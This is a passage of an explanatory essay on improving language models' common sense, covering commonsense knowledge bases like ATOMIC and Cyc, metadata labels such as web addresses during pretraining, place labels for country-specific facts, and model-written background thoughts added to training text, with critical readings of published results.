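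Even these collections cover little of everyday life. In *Acquiring and Modeling Abstract Commonsense Knowledge via Conceptualization*, He, Fang and colleagues (2022) checked how many of the concepts in Probase, a very large catalogue of concepts from the web, appear in the collections' events. ATOMIC-2020 covers 0.76% of them. DISCOS, which a program generated, has 25 times as many events but still covers only 8%. Coverage also differs between similar events. ATOMIC-2020 records that somebody with flu wants to get hydrated, but not that somebody with a cold does.

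One remedy is to train a model to fill the gaps. Researchers fine-tuned a language model called COMET on triples from ATOMIC, so that it writes the last part of a triple when given the event and the relation. It accepts events that aren't in ATOMIC, but He and colleagues found mistakes in a later version. It failed to generate the fact that people catch colds from being around someone sick, although ATOMIC-2020 contains that fact, and it linked the cause of chickenpox to chickens. These examples are hand-picked, so they don't show how often COMET is wrong.

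He and colleagues tried a different remedy by making the facts more general. Their system turns "PersonX gets flu" into "PersonX gets [disease]" and keeps only consequences that hold for diseases in general, such as seeing a doctor. It produced 2.95 million general triples. They inspected a random 100 of those that had passed the system's own filter and found that 71% were valid. At that rate, a model trained on the full collection would learn from more than 800,000 invalid triples.

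### Turning one rule into training text

Take the rule that decides the car-wash question, "to wash a thing at a place, the thing must be there". It goes through four forms on its way into a training set, and the first three look like this:

| Form | Example |
|---|---|
| Rule in logic | For every event e, thing x and place p: washing(e, x) ∧ happensAt(e, p) ⇒ locatedAt(x, p) during e |
| Triple | (wash car at car wash, HasPrerequisite, take car to car wash) |
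| Sentence | Before you wash a car at a car wash, you need to take the car there. |

The symbol ∧ means "and", and ⇒ means "implies". In the logical rule, x stands for the same thing on both sides of the arrow, so whatever somebody is washing has to be there. The rule therefore also covers a dog at a grooming salon and a duvet at a launderette. The triple has no variable and covers only cars, so somebody would have to write more triples for the dog and the duvet, or rely on the model to generalize from the car. A template then turns the relation "HasPrerequisite" into ordinary words.

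The last form is the training text itself. Developers can add the sentence to the corpus unchanged, and the model learns to predict its words. They can also turn the triple into a multiple-choice question, a method that goes back to *Knowledge-driven Data Construction for Zero-shot Evaluation in Commonsense Question Answering* (2020). The first two parts of the triple become the question ("Robin washes a car at the car wash. What did Robin need to do first?") and the third part becomes the right answer ("take the car there"). Wrong answers, such as "buy a stamp", come from unrelated triples with the same relation. Training then adjusts the model until the right answer scores higher than each wrong one by a set margin.

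This method produces wrong answers that are too easy to reject. A model can rule out "buy a stamp" because stamps have nothing to do with cars. A useful wrong answer would be "walk there without the car", but random sampling will almost never produce it.

A third option is to write a short decision that uses the fact:

- Dana wants her car washed at a place 50 metres away. The staff wash cars on the premises, so the car has to go there. Dana should drive.
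- Dana wants to buy a gift card at the same car wash. She doesn't need the car for that, so she can walk.

This takes more writing than stating the fact alone, but it shows the model how the fact leads to a choice and when the fact stops mattering.

### What happened when researchers trained models on such facts

The early experiments changed how programs represent single words. Speer and colleagues started with lists of numbers that represent word meanings, learned from ordinary text. They adjusted the numbers so that words linked in ConceptNet moved closer together. Using the adjusted lists, their system correctly answered 56.1% of a set of analogy questions from the SAT, a US university entrance exam. This matched the best earlier system and came close to the average human test-taker.

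He and colleagues later tested the multiple-choice method on two language models, RoBERTa (340 million parameters) and DeBERTa (435 million), both tiny by today's standards. They trained both models on questions made from ATOMIC, then gave them five existing tests without any training on those tests. The table shows the percentage of right answers.

| Test | RoBERTa before | RoBERTa after | DeBERTa before | DeBERTa after | People |
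|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a-NLI (explaining what happened between two events) | 65.5 | 70.8 | 59.9 | 76.0 | 91.4 |
| CommonsenseQA | 45.0 | 64.2 | 25.4 | 67.0 | 88.9 |
| PIQA | 67.6 | 72.1 | 44.8 | 78.0 | 94.9 |
| Social IQa | 47.3 | 63.1 | 47.8 | 62.1 | 86.9 |
| WinoGrande | 57.5 | 59.2 | 50.3 | 76.0 | 94.1 |
| Average | 56.6 | 65.9 | 45.6 | 71.8 | 91.2 |

DeBERTa's average gain of 26 points is large, but its starting scores are suspicious. Before training, it did worse than random guessing on PIQA, probably because it was failing at the multiple-choice format. Its WinoGrande score then rose by almost 26 points, while RoBERTa gained less than two from the same facts. The training probably helped DeBERTa use what it had already learned in pretraining, since ATOMIC can hardly have taught it that much about pronouns.

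RoBERTa's results are a better guide to what the facts contributed. It gained 19 points on CommonsenseQA and 16 on Social IQa, but only 2 to 5 on the other three tests. Social IQa's questions are based on events from ATOMIC, so that gain is weak evidence of transfer. CommonsenseQA comes from ConceptNet, so its gain is stronger evidence. But the comparison had no control run with scrambled facts, so practice with the format may explain part of that gain.

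Training on more facts didn't always help. ATOMIC-10X is a much larger collection that researchers extracted from a language model instead of collecting from people. After training on it, RoBERTa averaged 63.8%, two points lower than with the original ATOMIC, and DeBERTa averaged 71.4%, also slightly lower. Adding He and colleagues' general triples to the original ATOMIC raised both models' averages by 1.2 to 1.4 points, even though some of those triples contained errors. This brought DeBERTa to 73.2%, three points above the version of ChatGPT that He and colleagues tested.

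It is less clear whether stated facts still help today's much stronger models. *Com²* (2025) trained two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on about 8,400 examples of commonsense reasoning, including questions about decisions and about what would have happened otherwise. Both improved significantly on the main test, and training on simpler tasks helped with more complex ones. Part of the gain may again have come from learning the format, because the models had struggled with questions that have several right answers. On the harder test, they still did worse than models built to reason at length before answering.

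*Learning Concepts, Not Tokens* (2026) used no knowledge base, but its results suggest a related limit, that training can improve answers to factual questions without improving answers to commonsense ones. It added a concept-based training objective to the usual next-token prediction. The resulting models did better than models with ordinary training on science and factual questions, but only matched them on HellaSwag, PIQA and WinoGrande, which test common sense. Neither study tested a leading model of 2026. Such models probably know the common facts already, so rarer facts are the most likely to help.

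### The objection that no list is ever complete

The oldest argument against writing common sense down is that the job never ends. Even a simple rule like "To wash a car at a car wash, take the car there" has exceptions. The car may already be there, a mobile car-wash service may come to the owner's home, or somebody may be going only to buy a gift card. These exceptions can have exceptions of their own. If the mobile service refuses to work on a public street, for example, the owner has to move the car. Lenat and Marcus give a similar chain, in which teachers mostly sit, gym teachers don't, one particular gym teacher does, and so on. If every exception can have its own exceptions, no finite list of rules covers every case, and a program that relies on the list will eventually get one wrong.

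Two classic problems in AI make this argument more precise. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the first, the frame problem, in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (1969). A program that reasons in logic needs to know both what an action changes and what it leaves unchanged. Driving to the car wash changes where the car is, but not its colour, its owner or the price of bread. With n kinds of action and m properties, the programmer may have to write as many as n × m statements that something stays the same, which is 100,000 statements for 100 actions and 1,000 properties.

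Nobody can list everything an action requires, a related difficulty that McCarthy later called the "qualification problem". Driving to the car wash, for example, requires a key, fuel, four sound tyres, an open road, an awake driver and an unblocked exhaust pipe.

Default rules are the standard answer to both problems. They let a program assume that things stay as they were and that nothing unusual interferes, unless it has information to the contrary. Cyc uses default rules and generally prefers the more specific of two conflicting arguments, so a rule about gym teachers overrides a rule about teachers. Defaults make the list much shorter, but the program still has to identify which exception applies.

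The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought that rules could never solve that last problem. Every rule holds only if everything else is equal, and working out what that means in a given situation would take another rule with the same condition, and so on without end. In his view, people escape this regress because they rely on practical know-how instead of rules.

The best defense of training data is that a learner doesn't need a complete list of facts and rules. A child who has seen a few errands doesn't need a separate rule for boats. Similarly, a model adjusts its parameters to fit many examples at once, and the result also applies to cases outside the training set. RoBERTa's gain on CommonsenseQA is modest evidence of this, since those questions came from a different collection. Generalizing this way also largely resolves the frame problem, because a language model doesn't need a written statement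 that driving doesn't change the price of bread.

The objection therefore fails as an argument against using facts as training data, though Lenat's hope of covering common sense by hand remains unrealistic. But a model's generalisations depend on the examples it sees. If a thousand training texts say that the car, the dog or the duvet must be there, and none mentions buying a gift card, the model may well learn that any trip to a car wash requires a car. Over-applying constraints is already the more common mistake in leading models, and one-sided training could make it worse. The training set needs enough exceptions, though not every one, to teach the model that the answer depends on whether the errand does anything to the car.

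Nobody can be sure how much training material is enough, because Davis's sampling problem applies to training sets as much as to Cyc. If developers test only the kinds of exception they thought of while writing the training set, they won't find the kinds they left out.

### Generating training text from Cyc

Lenat and Marcus wanted to combine Cyc with language models. They argue that language models produce plausible text without reliable reasoning, and that Cyc reasons reliably but covers too little and handles ordinary language poorly. Most of their proposals connect the two systems after training. Cyc could check a model's answers, draw further conclusions from a conversation, or supply an explanation that people can audit. The language model could translate English into CycL so that Cyc grows faster.

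Lenat and Marcus suggest having Cyc generate "millions or billions of default-true statements" as training text for future models, since it can derive far more statements than its staff ever wrote. They also suggest that a version of Cyc that handled language better could filter false statements out of the training corpus or add the context that makes them true.

They report no experiment on this, and their examples of language model errors date from 2023. In one, ChatGPT failed to say whether Vladimir Putin believes that cats can breathe.

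Choosing which facts to include would be a serious difficulty. Lenat and Marcus say Cyc can work out trillions of trillions of everyday conclusions, such as how many thumbs Abraham Lincoln's great-grandmother had. Almost none of these would help anybody decide anything, and they would take up training that could have gone to better text. Access to Cyc is another obstacle. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) describes it as a complex proprietary system and suggests that its closed nature may be why it had so little influence on AI research.

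Cyc's contexts and exceptions may be more useful for training than its number of facts. A triple like the car-wash one records what is usually true, but not when it fails. Cyc can record the situations in which a rule holds, along with its exceptions. A developer could use these records to generate pairs of examples that differ in one detail and call for opposite actions, like Dana's two errands, and then check whether a model trained on them becomes more selective about when to apply a rule.

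## Labelling documents with their source, place, topic and quality

Every statement in Cyc belongs to a context in which it holds. Web pages also come with some context, such as an address, a date and a country, but developers usually remove it before training. Gao, Wettig and colleagues point out in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) that a model therefore treats a joke about Apple's chief executive ("Tim doesn't cook anymore") as the same kind of text as his biography.

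Metadata conditioning keeps this information. Developers put a label in front of each document and train the model to predict the document given the label. The labels might improve the model's common sense by helping it allow for reporting bias. For example, a model that sees which texts come from newspapers could learn that murders are common in newspapers rather than in everyday life.

An early example is CTRL, a language model from 2019, whose developers put source labels in front of its training documents so that users could choose the style of its output. In 2023, Tomasz Korbak and colleagues tagged training text with scores for how well it matched human preferences, which let users ask for the preferred kind. In 2024, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li mixed invented biographies with unrelated text and found that a special token in front of the biographies helped a model memorise more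 of them.

### How the training works

Gao and colleagues, who work at Princeton, turned the idea into a recipe for ordinary pretraining, which they named MeCo:

1. Take the domain name from each document's web address, such as "en.wikipedia.org". Web crawls record addresses anyway, so this costs almost nothing.
2. Write "URL:" and the domain name at the top of the document, followed by a blank line.
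3. Train on these labelled documents for the first 90% of the run. The model reads the label, but the loss counts only the document's own tokens.
4. Remove the labels for the last 10%, the cooldown. Training continues from the same parameters and on the same schedule, using documents the model hasn't seen.

The label is the context c to the right of the bar in the training formula, and the sum excludes the label's tokens. In early trials, Gao and colleagues found that including them slightly lowered test scores. Leaving them out makes sense because the ability to predict web addresses isn't useful.

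The cooldown is necessary because people don't usually put a web address before their questions. When Gao and colleagues trained a model only on labelled text and tested it without labels, it averaged 50.3% on ten tests, against 55.7% for a model trained without labels. The score on CommonsenseQA fell from 64.8% to 37.2%, but the scores on PIQA and WinoGrande each fell by only about 1.5 points.

The cooldown brought the CommonsenseQA score back to 63.8%. An ordinary model trained from scratch on 16 billion tokens, the same number as the cooldown used, scored only 56.0%. So the cooldown probably restored the model's ability to use knowledge it had already learned from labelled text.

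The exact arrangement seems to matter little. Spreading the unlabelled 10% through the whole run gave an average of 56.4%, compared with 56.7% for the cooldown. A cooldown of 20% did equally well, and one of 30% did slightly worse.

### What a label spares the model

A model that reads an unlabelled text has to work out from the words what kind of text it is. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, express this with a formula. For a next token x and possible sources f,

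p(x | context) = Σ p(x | context, f) · p(f | context),

where the sum runs over all sources. The second factor is the probability of each source given the words so far, and the first is the probability of the next token if the text comes from that source. The prediction is an average over sources, weighted by how likely each one is. The model needn't calculate these factors separately, but any accurate prediction has to agree with the formula.

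As an example with invented numbers, suppose an article that begins "The school year starts in" has a 0.8 probability of coming from an American newspaper and a 0.2 probability of coming from an Australian one. The next word is "September" with probability 0.9 in the American paper and 0.05 in the Australian one. Without a label, the best estimate of the probability of "September" is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.73, but with a label that names the Australian paper, it is 0.05.

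With the label, the model doesn't have to infer the source. During training, the label also makes it easier for the model to associate "September" with American papers rather than with school years in general.

The formula also shows that labels can't supply a fact that is missing from every source. They help a model choose among the statements in different sources. If diaries, newspapers and car-wash advertisements all leave out the fact that the car has to be at the car wash, labelling each document by its source doesn't add it.

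### Higher averages, but little change in common sense

In their main experiment, Gao and colleagues trained models with 1.6 billion parameters on 160 billion tokens of filtered web text. They then gave the models ten tests, with five worked examples before each question. Labels raised the average score from 55.7% to 56.7%. A model trained without labels needed 240 billion tokens to reach the same score, so by that measure labels reduced the training data needed by a third.

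Five of the ten tests concern common sense, and on those the labels made no difference:

| Test | No labels | Labels and cooldown | No labels, 240 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 64.8 | 63.8 | 64.1 |
| HellaSwag | 66.7 | 67.3 | 67.7 |
| PIQA | 74.3 | 73.4 | 74.7 |
| Social IQa | 54.2 | 52.6 | 54.9 |
| WinoGrande | 62.0 | 64.2 | 62.8 |
| Mean of these five | 64.4 | 64.3 | 64.8 |
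| Mean of all ten | 55.7 | 56.7 | 56.7 |

Most of the improvement came from two other tests. Scores rose by 5.2 points on OpenBookQA, which covers school science, and by 3.3 on TruthfulQA, which covers popular misconceptions. OpenBookQA could arguably count as a sixth commonsense test, because its questions combine science with everyday facts. Including it would turn the tiny loss into a gain of about three quarters of a point.

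However, scores on these two tests don't rise steadily with training. The ordinary model scored 50.2% on OpenBookQA after 48 billion tokens and 46.0% at the end. On TruthfulQA it scored 39.1% after 16 billion tokens, higher than either finished model's score.

Gao and colleagues trained each model only once. To estimate how much scores vary by chance, they repeated the last 10% of the ordinary run with different data, giving three runs in all. The ten-test average ranged from 55.5% to 55.7%, and the mean of the five commonsense tests from 64.0% to 64.5%. The labelled model's commonsense mean, 64.3%, is within that range. The three runs shared their first 90%, so fully separate runs would probably differ more.

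Their results for other model sizes and other web text collections are a better check. The table shows the change due to labels, in percentage points.

| Model and training text | Ten tests | Five commonsense tests |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters, DCLM | +0.2 | +0.4 |
| 1.6 billion, DCLM | +1.0 | −0.1 |
| 3 billion, DCLM | +0.6 | +0.7 |
| 8 billion, DCLM (half the tokens) | +0.6 | −0.2 |
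| 1.6 billion, C4 | +1.1 | −0.4 |
| 1.6 billion, RefinedWeb | +0.8 | +0.7 |

The ten-test average rose all six times, which makes a general benefit likely even with single runs. The commonsense mean rose three times and fell three times, with an average change of about +0.2. If labels improve common sense at all in this setup, the effect is too small for these experiments to detect.

### Web addresses against coarser labels

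Two studies from EPFL, a Swiss university, found more benefit from labels, at least from web addresses. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web text. They labelled 90% of the text and mixed the unlabelled 10% in throughout. Some models got full web addresses, which helped. Others got either a score for how educational the page was or its topic and format, and neither of these helped.

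Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond URLs*, then tried finer versions of the labels that had failed. Their table of nine tests again includes the five commonsense tests:

| Label in front of the text | CommonsenseQA | Mean of five commonsense tests | Mean of all nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.1 | 51.0 | 46.7 |
| Empty markers | 43.5 | 50.9 | 46.7 |
| Full web address | 46.9 | 51.8 | 47.7 |
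| Quality, three levels | 41.0 | 50.6 | 46.6 |
| Quality, two-digit score | 45.4 | 51.2 | 47.3 |
| Topic and format, 576 combinations | 42.6 | 50.5 | 46.7 |
| Topic and format, free wording | 46.0 | 51.2 | 47.3 |

The scores can't be compared with Princeton's because the two groups used different test software. Within the table, adding web addresses raised the commonsense mean by 0.8 points. Adding the three-level quality score lowered the CommonsenseQA result by 4.1 points, while a finer version of the quality score left it unchanged.

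The later study therefore revises the earlier conclusion that only addresses help. The models with two-digit quality scores and with addresses both matched the ordinary model's final average after 60% of the training, and the model with freely worded topics matched it after 80%. Princeton's results also favour detailed labels. Labelling documents only with the ending of the domain name, such as "org", gave an average of 56.2%, half a point less than using the full domain name.

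Using finer labels together didn't combine their benefits, though. A model given both an address and a two-digit quality score learned faster at first but ended no better than an ordinary model.

The small number of training runs again limits what the table can show. *Beyond URLs* reports the average of three runs for each setting that beat the ordinary model, but only one run for the ordinary model. If that run scored unusually low, the table overstates every gain. The empty markers illustrate the problem, because the CommonsenseQA score was 1.6 points lower with them even though they contain no information.

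A gain of 0.8 on five tests is therefore suggestive at best. The evidence that the coarse quality score does harm is somewhat stronger, because the harm also appeared when Fan and colleagues asked the questions without worked examples. In that setting, the ordinary model scored 42.3% on CommonsenseQA, the model with quality scores 38.3%, and a separately trained model with both quality scores and addresses 38.2%.

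The earlier EPFL study also failed to reproduce MeCo's result. With the cooldown recipe, the nine-test average was 46.7%, the same as without labels. The groups used different training text, models and test software, any of which could explain the difference. Web addresses helped in both laboratories, but only Princeton's experiments support the cooldown version.

### Naming a source when asking the question

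A user can also put a label in front of a question, as Fan and colleagues did with the models whose CommonsenseQA scores had dropped. Writing "Quality Score: 5" before the questions raised the quality-trained model's score from 41.0% to 44.3%. Putting a suitable topic and format first raised the topic-trained model's score from 42.6% to 46.0%. Both models had evidently kept most of their everyday knowledge but had trouble using it without the label.

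Gao and colleagues saw a larger effect when they asked CommonsenseQA questions without worked examples. Their labelled model scored 54.7% with no address, 60.9% with the address of the trivia site Fact Monster, and 53.6% with that of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. The model's parameters were the same each time, and an address contains none of the answers. The model must therefore have already had the knowledge it needed for the extra correct answers. This is another case of a model having facts it doesn't always use, and a few words of context helped it use more of them.

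The address may have helped mainly by showing that a quiz was coming. Worked examples show that too, and when the model was given five of them, adding an invented address, quizsmart.com, raised its score by only 1.4 points, from 63.8% to 65.2%. The ordinary model gained almost as much from the address (1.3 points) and scored higher, at 66.1%. So a model may not need training on labels to benefit from one.

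A developer could put a label in the hidden instructions that come before every conversation, even though someone who asks about a car wash isn't taking a quiz. But the model might then raise practical requirements everywhere, including where they don't apply.

Labels can also pull a model away from the facts. Fan and colleagues amplified a label's influence by computing a score for each possible next token twice, once with the label and once without, and combining the two:

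score = score without label + γ · (score with label − score without label)

At γ = 1 the label has its normal effect, and larger values exaggerate it. With γ = 1.5 and a label for health articles, an AI judge rated the model's continuations of health texts at 9.07 out of 10, up from 8.01 without the label. But with γ = 2 and a label for fashion blogs, the model wrote that Julius Caesar was assassinated because "of his taste in makeup". A label indicates what a source is likely to write, and what a source writes isn't always true.

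### Labels that nobody can read

The benefit of web addresses does not seem to depend on the model learning what the names mean, for example that Wikipedia is an encyclopedia. Gao and colleagues replaced every domain name with a random string, such as "7dsjuj3a-olp0", and the average over ten tests stayed at 56.7%. The average of the five commonsense tests was 64.7%, against 64.3% with readable names.

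The name evidently doesn't need to be readable, since all pages from one site still share the same random string. A model can learn what a string stands for from the pages labelled with it. Labelling rare sites also helped. When Gao and colleagues kept only the most common 0.2% of addresses, which cover 42% of the text, and marked the rest "unknown", the average fell to 56.4%.

The researchers offer two guesses about why grouping helps. The model may identify which groups are worth learning from, or it may better organise what it learns. Either would make training more efficient without giving the model the understanding that a person gets from seeing where a text was published.

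Grouping can't be the whole explanation. *Beyond URLs* also describes a model trained with the same five meaningless tokens in front of every labelled text. Identical tokens can't group documents, yet the average across the nine tests rose from 46.7% to 47.1%. The model had learned to use the tokens differently for good and bad documents, in effect creating its own quality label. Its average on the five commonsense tests was 50.9%, no better than the ordinary model's.

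The model paid most attention to the "https://" at the start of each address, even though it is the same for nearly every page. Training with that part alone didn't help. A label can also make a text easier to predict without teaching the model much. The last part of an address often summarises the page, as in "/wiki/Metadata", and the model could copy words from it. Training with only this part made the loss fall almost as fast as training with full addresses, but the average score rose by only 0.2 points, compared with 1.0 for full addresses.

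Developers can avoid that shortcut by putting the label after the text and including it in the loss, so that the model has to predict the label from the text. In *Beyond URLs*, the three-level quality score had hurt CommonsenseQA results when it came before the text. Moving it to the end brought CommonsenseQA to 46.0% and the mean of the five commonsense tests to 51.5%. Two-digit scores worked less well at the end, possibly because training focused too much on predicting the exact digits.

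### When the prompt is too short

Training on labelled documents can make a model worse at recognising the source of unlabelled ones. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) studied this in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* using artificial languages, where the correct label is always known. A program generated each sequence of symbols in five steps and chose between two sets of rules at each step, which gives 2⁵ = 32 possible grammars. The labels named the rule sets used in the first step, the first three steps or all five, and half of the training sequences had no labels.

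They then gave each model the beginning of a sequence without labels and checked whether it could finish the sequence grammatically. The table shows the percentage of successes by the number of symbols given.

| Steps labelled in training | 5 symbols | 10 symbols | 25 symbols | 50 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0 | 83.4 | 81.6 | 83.4 |
| One | 80.2 | 82.0 | 88.4 | 86.0 |
| Three | 7.2 | 88.4 | 87.8 | 85.6 |
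| All five | 0.0 | 74.0 | 83.0 | 82.4 |

With five symbols, training on detailed labels severely hurt performance. With 25 or more symbols, labels for one or three steps improved performance by 2 to 7 points. Labels for all five steps never helped much, so more detail isn't always better.

Higuchi and colleagues explain this with a formula like the one above. A model trained with labels becomes good at predicting the text given the source, p(x | context, f), but worse at identifying the source from the text, p(f | context). A long prompt makes the source obvious, so this weakness no longer matters. Probes of the models' hidden states support this explanation. After five symbols, the probes identified the grammar no better than chance in models trained on three or five labels, but did better in the unlabelled model.

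One result fits the explanation poorly. All the models had practically the same average next-token loss on unlabelled sequences, even at the fifth symbol. Higuchi and colleagues suggest that the better factor and the worse one cancel out, but it would be odd for them to cancel so exactly at every position while the success rate for finishing a sequence falls from 81% to zero.

Still, the EPFL group found a milder version of the pattern in ordinary text. In the first study, web addresses raised the nine-test average by 1.1 points when five worked examples came before each question, but by only 0.2 points without them. Without examples, web addresses slightly lowered the CommonsenseQA score, from 42.3% to 41.6%. Prompt length may not be the only cause, since worked examples also show what kind of answer is wanted.

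This matters for everyday advice because people often ask for it in a sentence or two. The car-wash question, for example, gives a model little from which to identify a source. A finished assistant also receives the developer's instructions and has been fine-tuned, either of which might remove the problem. The Princeton and EPFL experiments cover only pretraining, so they don't test this.

### Place labels and facts that differ by country

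The purpose of labels is clearer where everyday knowledge differs by place. In *MAPLE*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) note that a model asked when the school year starts will typically answer September, which is right in the United States but wrong in Australia. They suspect that models have usually memorised the other answers too, but fail to match each answer to its place.

To test this, they trained models on 41.9 billion tokens of English-language news, with and without labels for the web address, country and continent. They also wrote 1,700 pairs of questions that have different answers in two countries, such as which agency publishes the census. A model counted as switching only if its ranking of the two answers moved towards the right one in both countries.

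| Model size | Ordinary training, place given with the question | Training with place labels, place given with the question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 6.0% | 7.8% |
| 3 billion parameters | 21.4% | 24.1% |

Training with labels added 1.7 points for the smaller model and 2.8 for the larger one. That is a real advantage if it replicates, but tripling the model's size added about 15 points, and even the best model failed to switch for three quarters of the pairs. Mukherjee and colleagues used a single random seed for all their models, so part of the difference could be due to chance.

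They also report larger gains of 6.7 and 9.2 points in plain accuracy on these questions. Those figures compare a labelled model that was told the place with an ordinary model that wasn't, so much of the gain may come from being told the place.

The most promising result for common sense is on BLEnD, a test of everyday knowledge in different cultures, where the larger labelled model gained 13.5 points. That is much more than labels added on any test in the Princeton or EPFL experiments, perhaps because BLEnD's answers depend on what the labels describe. On a test of social norms, the gain was a more typical 5.1 points.

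The web address alone provided most of the benefit, since addresses often contain a country code or the name of a local newspaper. But labels couldn't replace missing text. When Mukherjee and colleagues left out one continent's news, the model was worse at predicting text from that continent, whichever labels they used. Developers still need text from Nairobi if they want a model to know what people there take for granted.

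### Labels in a large model, and labels for parts of a text

The experiments so far used models of 8 billion parameters or fewer, but at least one company has used labels at a much larger scale. StepFun's *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a model with 196 billion parameters trained on 17.2 trillion tokens. Each training example begins with a readable line that gives its type (such as code, book or web page), language, subject and source.

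StepFun counted the label's tokens in the loss for about the first 3.8 trillion tokens of training and then left them out. It reasons that the model first learns what the labels mean, and training can then focus on the text. Princeton's recipe leaves them out from the start. StepFun's published comparisons of model designs vary the attention mechanism and not the labels, so they don't show what the labels contributed, but the model does show that labelling is practical at this size.

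A single label for a whole document is also crude, because a blog post may begin with an errand, move on to a recipe and end in a political argument. LIME, a method from December 2025, instead adds linguistic information, such as the part of speech, to each token. This information describes the language more than the situation, so it seems unlikely to supply everyday knowledge.

Castillo and colleagues label 128-token stretches of text by content. They run each stretch through Gemma 3, a Google model, and use a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's hidden states down into thousands of features, many of which people can interpret. After filtering the features and grouping similar ones, they had 844 labels for their main model, which has 3 billion parameters. During training, the model receives the labels that apply to the coming stretch, along with some that don't. It also learns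 to predict the labels for the next stretch, so that it can supply its own when none are given.

Castillo and colleagues wanted a model that people can steer reliably. Their labels reach the model through a separate channel that the text can't alter, whereas in the Princeton recipe a few casual sentences in a prompt may lead a model to treat the text as part of a forum. The Castillo group's model resisted hostile prompts better than comparable open models did.

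The method was not designed to teach common sense, but it could mark the passages where somebody plans an errand or notices that a tool is missing, which a web address cannot do. This would work only if the older model, Gemma 3, already has features for such things. If it does not detect an unstated requirement, the label will leave that requirement out.

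## Writing the missing background into the text itself

To supply background that labels don't provide, several groups have tried using a language model to work out what the writer of each passage left unsaid and write it into the training text. A label can show that a sentence comes from a blog about commuting, for example, but not that the car in it is still at the car wash.

The argument for adding background to a text is that the text is a compressed result of its author's thinking. *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts* (Ruan, Band and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's remark that "GPT-4 is humanity's butterfly". Hinton knew that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on an enormous amount of human writing, and he compared this to a caterpillar turning what it has eaten into a butterfly, but the remark doesn't explain any of this. A person who works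 it out learns more from the remark than one who memorises the words, and Ruan and colleagues expected the same of a model that trains on the reasoning along with the text.

They wanted to get more out of a limited supply of text, since computing power is growing faster than the amount people write. They tested the method on mathematics and weren't trying to teach common sense. But they instructed the model that writes the thoughts to supply the background knowledge a text leaves out, which the car-wash question also requires.

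### Placing a thought next to its passage

Ruan and colleagues prepared the training text as follows:

1. Split each document at sentence boundaries into passages of one to 20 sentences, about eight on average.
2. Show GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, each passage along with the three before it. Ask for "the missing background knowledge and the reasoning traces underlying each claim", in short, plain sentences.
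3. Toss a coin to decide whether this latent thought goes before or after its passage, and add a marker that records which.
4. Train a smaller model on the result with ordinary next-token prediction.

Let X be the passage and Z the thought. When the thought comes first, the model learns the probability of both together,

p(Z, X) = p(Z) · p(X | Z),

so it learns to produce the background and then to predict the passage with its help. When the thought comes second, the model learns q(Z | X), the probability of a thought given a passage it has already read. One set of parameters learns both tasks, and all these probabilities also depend on the earlier text.

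This recipe counts the added tokens in the loss, unlike the Princeton recipe for web addresses. That makes sense because users won't write out the background themselves, so the model has to produce it. Doing so from the earlier text alone is harder than what GPT-4o-mini did, since it was given the passage it was explaining.

### A useful thought and a wrong one

One document, a blog post, uses water draining from a bathtub to explain how a spinning planet drags space around with it. The post describes an experiment with an orbiting gyroscope, whose axis should stay put unless space is twisting. It doesn't explain why, but GPT-4o-mini's thought adds that a gyroscope keeps its axis because angular momentum is conserved. The writer evidently took this for granted, but a reader who doesn't know physics would need it.

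The post also explains that random currents make the water swirl, and that the Earth's rotation has nothing to do with it. In the comments, a reader asks why the water then always turns the same way. Before this comment, GPT-4o-mini inserted a thought stating that the Coriolis effect, which comes from the Earth's rotation, "plays a significant role", and gave a formula to support it. This claim is a popular misconception about bathtubs and contradicts the post.

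The mistake probably follows from the instruction. GPT-4o-mini had to supply the thinking behind the next passage, and the commenter who wrote that passage was wrong. The model reconstructed the commenter's error quite well but presented it as fact. A thought that began "The commenter believes that" would have been accurate and useful. Web text contains many mistaken claims, so the instruction should distinguish between what is true and what a writer assumes.

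### Results on mathematics

Ruan and colleagues continued training TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, on 480 million tokens of mathematical web text. They tested several versions of this text, training on each for 8 billion tokens, so the model saw the material repeatedly. One comparison used 8 billion tokens of fresh text instead. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on MATH (competition problems), GSM8K (school word problems) and MMLU-STEM (multiple-choice questions on science and mathematics).

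| Training text | MATH | GSM8K | MMLU-STEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original text, repeated | 5.7 | 5.8 | 27.3 |
| Fresh text, no repetition | 11.2 | 13.3 | 30.6 |
| Plain paraphrases | 11.1 | 12.4 | 31.4 |
| Paraphrases with added reasoning | 19.4 | 21.1 | 34.5 |
| Thoughts mixed with unrelated passages | 22.4 | 20.2 | 33.3 |
| Thoughts next to their own passages | 25.4 | 33.6 | 35.9 |

GPT-4o-mini wrote all the paraphrases and thoughts, so the last four rows compare different uses of the same stronger model. Plain paraphrases were about as good as fresh text. Adding reasoning to them raised the MATH score by 8 points, and keeping the reasoning separate from the passage, as a latent thought, raised it by another 6.

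The row with unrelated passages comes close to the placebo that a test of added context needs. On MATH, separating the thoughts from their passages reduced a 20-point gain by only 3 points. The model therefore seems to have benefited mainly from reading a lot of clear mathematical reasoning, whether or not it explained the passage beside it. On GSM8K, however, the pairing added 13 points. This result is more encouraging for common sense, because GSM8K's word problems describe everyday situations such as shopping. But Ruan and colleagues also marked and mixed the thoughts differently in the two versions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the pairing.

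The gain also depended on the model writing a latent thought before each answer, as it did in the main test. When Ruan and colleagues had it reason in ordinary text instead, its MATH score fell to 20.3%, little better than after training on paraphrases with reasoning. An assistant trained this way might need to write out the situation before it answers the car-wash question, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did under Jo's most successful prompt.

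### A model that improves its own thoughts

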